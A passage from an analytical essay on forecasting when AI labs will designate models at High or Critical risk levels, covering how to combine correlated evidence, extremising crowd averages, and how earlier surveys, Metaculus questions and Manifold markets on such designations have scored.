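Nobody has measured the correlation between system cards and outside cyber tests, but we can guess it from how much of their noise has a common source. The card concerned GPT-5.6, while AISI's surprising results came from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so no test result appears in both. But the models belong to one generation, and labs often learn the same techniques at about the same time. A correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 seems plausible, which gives forecasts from 58% to 49%, close to the 50% from the trend calculation.

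The formula assumes that the two sources are equally informative. If one is twice as strong as the other (its two averages lie twice as far apart, relative to the noise) and their correlation is 0.5, the weaker one adds nothing. If the cyber results were the stronger source, the forecast would be 51%, the same as with the record and the cyber results alone. At higher correlations, the weaker source gets a negative weight, because it is mostly useful for estimating the noise in the stronger one. Guesses about ρ are too rough to justify using a negative weight, so a forecaster who gets one should use zero instead.

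*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that positive dependence can severely reduce the value of extra sources. In a model of this kind, n equally informative sources with correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1 / ρ. Ten system cards with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent cards, and a thousand would be worth no more than 1.25.

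### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

Research on crowds seems to support the opposite correction. Jonathan Baron and colleagues found in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that average forecasts match events better after being pushed towards 0 or 1. One reason they give is that random errors near the ends of the scale can go mainly in one direction, which pulls the average towards 50% but affects the median much less. The other is that each forecaster has only part of the available information and is suitably cautious, while the group has more reason to be confident.

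*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the second reason with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips land heads. Each expert gives a 2/3 chance that the next flip will be heads, so the average is also 2/3. Someone who knew about both flips would say 3/4, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. The average would be right if both experts had seen the same flip.

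The coin example also tests the correlation formula. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the two flips have a correlation of 1/4 given tomorrow's result, because both depend on the coin's unknown bias. Dividing the summed logarithms by 1.25 gives a combined ratio of 3.03, close to the exact answer of 3. Treating the flips as independent would give a ratio of 4, or a probability of 4/5.

Ville Satopää and two colleagues built a general model of this in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). When forecasters use identical information, their forecasts agree and need no extremising (pushing towards the extremes). As the overlap shrinks, the best method changes smoothly from averaging to something closer to voting, in which the forecasts add up. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average of a team working closely together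 needs little extremising, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot.

If several forecasters start from the same base rate and update on equally informative evidence, the geometric mean of their odds differs from the base-rate odds by some factor. Whoever combines the forecasts should raise that factor to the power n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their evidence, and multiply the base-rate odds by the result. Suppose five people start from the record's 26% and each reaches 41%, doubling the odds. If they have all read the same card and their evidence has a correlation of 0.9, the power is 1.09 and the combined forecast is 43%. If their evidence is mostly separate, with a correlation of 0.2, the power is 2.8 and the combined forecast is 71%.

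Most people forecasting a lab's risk level from outside read the same system card, the same trend charts and often the same newsletters, so their average forecast should be extremised (moved further from 50%) only slightly. A panel with one person from an outside testing company, one who follows chip supplies and one who knows how the lab's safety staff make decisions would justify a larger adjustment. The forecasters in Satopää's study of geopolitical questions could have known very different things, so the amount of extremising that worked best there may not suit forecasts based on system cards.

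### Three checks

A forecaster can avoid guessing ρ by estimating what each source adds once the others are known. For July, this means estimating how often a card would place the best model just below Critical when cyber results were already well above trend. The original estimates were 60% of periods that end in a designation and 30% of other periods. Given strong cyber results, such a card would be more likely in both cases, perhaps 65% and 50%. The card's likelihood ratio then falls from 2 to 1.3 and the forecast from 68% to 58%, about the same as with a correlation of 0.3.

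One way to test that answer is to drop one source and forecast again. With a correlation of 0.5, the July forecast is 54% with both pieces of evidence, 51% without the card, 41% without the cyber results and 26% without either. The card adds 15 points on its own but only three after the cyber results, because the two overlap. The forecaster has to make the new forecast from scratch, because dividing the old odds by the card's ratio of 2 would only undo the earlier multiplication and wouldn't show the overlap.

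It also helps to list what each source measures and where its data come from. For a forecast of whether Anthropic will announce that it has crossed its AI research threshold, the list might look like this.

| Evidence | What it measures | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| AECI in Anthropic's cards | How fast its best models improve on benchmarks | Anthropic's scores, mostly on internal benchmarks |
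| 87-hour horizon for Mythos Preview | The same scores, converted into hours | Anthropic's published AECI results |
| METR's 1.9 times | The same rate, with newer internal models | Scores that Anthropic gave METR |
| Staff polls | How much more productive employees think AI makes them | Slack polls and interviews at Anthropic |
| Naam's real-world horizons | The length of real research tasks that AI completes | Company data from OpenAI and Google |

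The top three rows should count as roughly one source. The staff polls are separate evidence because they measure something else, but they are weak because METR found such self-reports hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Naam's figures measure a different quantity and come from a different source, but they concern other companies.

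OpenAI's cards make double counting easier to spot. The contents list of the GPT-6.2 card separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess a level from "additional informational assessments". A result that OpenAI used to set the rating provides almost no information beyond the rating itself, but a result from the other group may.

### Throwing out too much

A forecaster who looks for overlap may start discarding every source that shares data with another, but even two sources with a correlation of 0.8 are slightly better than one. In July, the overlap between the cyber results and the card justified lowering the forecast from 68% to 54%. Dropping the cyber results entirely would have lowered it to 41%.

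A source that shares evidence with another is most valuable when the two disagree. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied on internal research tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR in earlier work. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speedup in AI research before full automation. The shared data could not have produced this disagreement, which reflected METR's own judgement of how far the evidence went.

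METR's November report also added evidence beyond Anthropic's scores. The index could have risen faster only because Anthropic was using more computing power, but METR had access to data on training compute and was confident that growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. That finding is evidence about whether AI itself caused the acceleration, which the AECI slope cannot show. thezvi suggests that Anthropic's line may have steepened partly because the company was catching up with OpenAI. On Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are now about level, after a period in which Anthropic trailed. Epoch's version therefore still helps a forecaster who has already used Anthropic's, because it includes other labs and can separate catching up from a general acceleration.

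## How well have forecasters done on these questions?

The likelihood ratios and delays in the July forecast are guesses. One way to check such guesses is to see how earlier forecasts of risk levels turned out. The largest set of these forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Respondents answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and most questions were about the end of 2025.

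According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part, and most heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. On the one High rating that the organisers could score, participants underestimated how fast OpenAI's risk levels would rise, though their views could easily have led them to overestimate it.

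### Three outcomes and a score of 0.26

The organisers asked whether OpenAI would report a model at a higher level than o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, in each of the four categories of its 2023 framework. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so a lower score is better.

| Category | Move | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
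|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The survey's three scores average 0.26, no better than the 0.25 that someone with no information would have scored by answering 50% every time. The biology question accounts for almost two-thirds of the total error.

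Three outcomes can't show much, though. If the medians had been exactly the right probabilities and the outcomes were independent, the survey would still have scored 0.26 or worse about 40% of the time. Because all three answers were Yes, someone who knew nothing about AI would have scored 0.01 by saying 90% to everything.

The two questions that the survey got right concerned the Medium level, which OpenAI abolished in April 2025. OpenAI had reported both moves by then, so respondents were in effect forecasting less than three months ahead. None of the four questions was about a top risk level.

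The score also depends on how the organisers settled the biology question. In May 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that it would resolve as ambiguous, since the new framework tracked the category differently, but the final results count it as a Yes. An ambiguous resolution would have left two questions, with an average score of 0.14. If the organisers had required proof that a model had reached High, the question would have resolved as No and the average over all three would have been 0.12. The same three forecasts therefore look worthless or quite good depending on one ruling that nobody could have predicted in December 2024.

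### Why the biology forecast was too low

Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch suggests two explanations. Forecasters overrated OpenAI's incentive to underreport a rise in risk, and they underrated how much AI could help people with little training create a biological threat. Epoch thinks the second mattered more, because reluctance to report should have affected every category equally.

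That last argument seems weak to me. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards before releasing a model rated High, while a Medium rating brought no comparable burden. A company that wanted to avoid trouble would have had more reason to hide a move to High, and High in biology was the question that respondents got wrong. Forecasters who expected concealment would therefore have made this pattern of errors.

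Epoch's preferred explanation is also hard to reconcile with how OpenAI made the designation. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025 as a precaution. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5, released the next month, could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Epoch writes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the bar by the end of 2025, but OpenAI did not find that any model met it until November 2026. That fits the result of the randomised trial, so respondents who doubted that AI would give novices much practical help in 2025 may have been right about that, but they wrongly assumed that OpenAI would wait for proof.

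OpenAI also gave more warning than these respondents expected. After the survey closed, it wrote in the card for its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and would probably cross the High threshold soon. It gave similar warning in cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported on 10 December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. As evidence, OpenAI published scores on a hacking exercise, which had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Eight weeks after the Axios report, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

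These cases are evidence against the idea that OpenAI usually hides a rise, though a rise it successfully hid would not appear in anyone's results.

### Benchmark scores were easier

The same respondents did better on questions about test scores, where they had a trend to extend. About a third of those who answered each question also gave an optional range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how often those ranges contained it.

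| Benchmark | Best score respondents saw | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |

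The forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, and for FrontierMath, though partly by luck in the latter case. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but a later correction raised it to 72.6%.

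The forecasters' clear miss was Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Epoch blames respondents who ignored the trend, and others who thought labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Cotra notes solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran, out of 40 in the benchmark.

Some of the error came from old data. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. Adding the median forecast rise of 27 points to 45% gives 72%, which halves the error. Extending a trend from an outdated score gives too low a forecast even if the slope is right. In July 2026, the best cyber models were beyond the range of the tests outsiders could run.

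The benchmark results give some confidence in forecasts of trends over a year, but less in forecasts of cybersecurity, where the forecast was too low and the ranges were too narrow. The cybersecurity result slightly supports placing the Critical threshold closer than the published scores suggested in July, and keeping a wide spread. But a designation also depends on a company's decision, and respondents were less accurate about other events outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their ranges contained that figure.

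Respondents' broader views about AI didn't predict their accuracy. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Cotra, who came third overall, judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and had done fine on the risk-level questions. Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three colleagues at the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st. He kept his own name off the leaderboard because he decided how to resolve and score the questions.

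### Small crowds and stale prices

The organisers also put their questions on Metaculus, where very few people answered. *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists three to five forecasters on each question. The forecast for a High rating in persuasion, with four people answering, moved by 18 points in one week. The Metaculus question on cybersecurity, *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*, attracted eight forecasters, and the one on model autonomy attracted six. Both resolved Yes.

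At one point the Metaculus forecasts closely matched the survey's medians of 60% for cybersecurity and 62.3% for the Cybench score. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the survey's organisers also ran the Metaculus page and the same people may have answered both.

On 8 July 2025, the Metaculus forecast for High in biology was 40%, with a range of 25% to 65% among nine forecasters. Nine days later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High. If that counts as a Yes, the forecast's Brier score is 0.36. The same question stood at 10% at another time, which shows how far a few people can move a forecast. Given OpenAI's warning about biology in June, 40% seems low. Some of the nine may not have updated their forecasts after the warning, or may have doubted that the question would count a rating under the new framework.

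Later evidence suggests that the wording mattered. *AI and Biological Risk*, published after GPT-5's release, quotes a forecast of 65% for the same question. By then, OpenAI had publicly treated two systems as High, so doubt about the technology can explain little of the remaining 35%.

Manifold's market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required an announcement made "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". On 12 April 2025, traders put the chance at 72%. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, as a precaution. A trader quoted the announcement in the market's comments, but the market was still open on 12 July, at 89%. *AI and Biological Risk* later quoted only 37% for a question with the same title. Someone who correctly predicted Anthropic's decision in April could still have lost the bet because the company had hedged its announcement.

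Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* is the closest thing to a forecast of a top risk level with a known result. At the end of January 2025, with nine traders, it gave a 6% chance for that year. Anthropic made no such announcement, so the forecast scores below 0.01. But a low forecast was easy to make, because Anthropic's policy, as the market quoted it, described ASL-4 as not yet defined because it was too far from existing systems.

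### Forecasts of dates

Metaculus also asks when OpenAI will first report that an AI has reached each risk level under its 2025 framework, for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk (*Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels*, Metaculus, 2025), and AI self-improvement (*Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels*, Metaculus, 2025). The table compares the median dates forecast in October and November 2025 with what OpenAI did. The median date is the date by which forecasters think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened.

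| Category and level | Forecasters | Median date | OpenAI's designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | 1 | 14 April 2026 | 17 July 2025 |
| Cybersecurity, High | 1 | 20 April 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | 1 | 23 April 2027 | 1 September 2026 |
| Self-improvement, High | 45 | 16 December 2028 | 17 November 2026 |
| Biology, Critical | 1 | 16 August 2027 | None by 4 December 2026 |
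| Self-improvement, Critical | 45 | September 2031 | None by 4 December 2026 |

Every designation that has happened came earlier than the forecast, by 2.5 months for High in cybersecurity and by 25 months for High in self-improvement. This comparison is biased toward forecasts that were too late, because two of the four median dates in the upper rows had not arrived by December 2026, and those forecasts could only have turned out too late or remained open. The two forecasts for April 2026 are a fairer test, but the one for biology is doubtful. It was still on display in October 2025, three months after OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High. The question asks when a model "achieved" the level, so the forecaster may not have counted a precautionary designation. Without the biology forecast, the only fair test is one forecast by one person.

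The forecast for self-improvement deserves more attention because 45 people contributed. In November 2025, their median date for reaching High was December 2028, 37 months away. If they had expected a constant chance each month, that median would have implied about a 22% chance of High by the end of 2026. On 1 October 2025, the median on Metaculus had been April 2029, so it moved almost four months earlier by November.

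Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* gave a higher figure for the same event, 31% by the end of 2026. This scores 0.48, better than the 0.61 for the 22% implied by the Metaculus median, but it is weak evidence that markets forecast better. Only three traders had taken part, using play money, and the Manifold prices were the same in September and December 2025, even though in those three months the Metaculus crowd had revised its forecast and OpenAI had warned that its next models might reach High in cybersecurity.

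The crowd expected Critical in self-improvement to come 33 months after High. If that gap were right and only the date for High wrong, Critical would come in about August 2029 instead of September 2031. This adjustment is crude, because the progress that led to High earlier than forecast might also shorten the gap, and OpenAI could have called its models High on weaker evidence than the crowd expected.

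One forecaster's median date for reaching Critical in biology is August 2027, which implies more than a 50% chance by the end of that year. The estimate suggested earlier was 30% to 40%, and one person's forecast, given without reasons, should raise it by one or two percentage points at most.

### Did anyone predict Critical in cybersecurity?

Forecasts of this event from before August 2026 are scarce. The clearest is the single Metaculus forecast in the table, which put the median date in April 2027. Assuming a constant monthly chance from November 2025, it implied a 42% chance by the end of 2026. Given that nothing had happened by 10 July 2026, the same monthly chance gives 20% for the rest of the year. That is close to the 26% from the record, but the agreement means little because the forecaster made the estimate before OpenAI reached High, two and a half months ahead of the expected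 date, and might have given a much earlier date for Critical afterwards.

Some experts came closer by asking whether existing models already met the threshold. On 25 July 2026, Fortune quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, who thought that an OpenAI model in use inside the company appeared to have met the Critical criteria. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical five weeks later. This doesn't prove Calvin right about the model he had in mind, since OpenAI repeated in August that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. But he was comparing the threshold with what a model had done in a real break-in, so a forecaster could have used his judgement as evidence that the threshold was near. His comment would justify a likelihood ratio above 1, though probably not a large one, because someone at an advocacy group may have been more likely than OpenAI to see a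 crossing.

### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, might do better on these questions. In its studies, the Forecasting Research Institute compares them with experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), some earned the title on Good Judgment Open, an online geopolitical forecasting tournament, and research has found that superforecasters stay accurate over several years when forecasting geopolitics. It is less clear whether this skill carries over to AI risk levels.

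The institute's biology study comes closest to testing forecasters on these questions. Superforecasters put the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe (more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) at 0.38%, and biology experts put it at 0.3%. The superforecasters estimated that the risk would rise to 0.7%, and the experts to 1.5%, if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on that test, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, so models had probably reached that level by 2025.

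Epoch cites the study as evidence that both groups drastically underestimated how much AI would help people. That is probably fair for written tests. The study's condition for laboratory work was harder to meet, and included AI helping 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not raise the completion rate, so the trial gives no reason to think that models from mid-2025 had met that condition, though its tasks were different.

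OpenAI bases its ratings mostly on written tests, simulations and expert judgement. A forecaster who waits for evidence of success in the laboratory will therefore tend to predict a designation later than it happens, even if their beliefs about what novices can do are accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters every few weeks or months. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The experts gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because both models were already public, but a question covering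 any restriction on access would have resolved two days after the survey closed.

Experts don't consistently give higher or lower probabilities than superforecasters. The experts put the chance of a major AI-caused disaster by 2050, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 62%, and the superforecasters put it at 70%. The superforecasters were more sceptical about faster AI research. METR (2025) reports a survey with the institute in which experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times, which makes 8% look low, but that estimate measures something different and covers only one company, so it doesn't settle the question yet.

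None of these results shows which group would be better at forecasting a designation a few months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* treats the link between short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question, which forecasts that resolve by 2030 should help answer. Until then, a good record of forecasting test scores a year ahead is only a modest reason to listen to someone about a distant top risk level.

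New surveys may not fill the gap quickly. Lifland describes the 2026 round as covering benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, and some of its questions depend on labs choosing to publish. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026*, which copies one of them, resolves as ambiguous if OpenAI releases no results that year. If labs publish less as their models become more dangerous, organisers will have to void more of the questions that matter most, and the forecasts they can still score will be disproportionately about labs that chose to publish.
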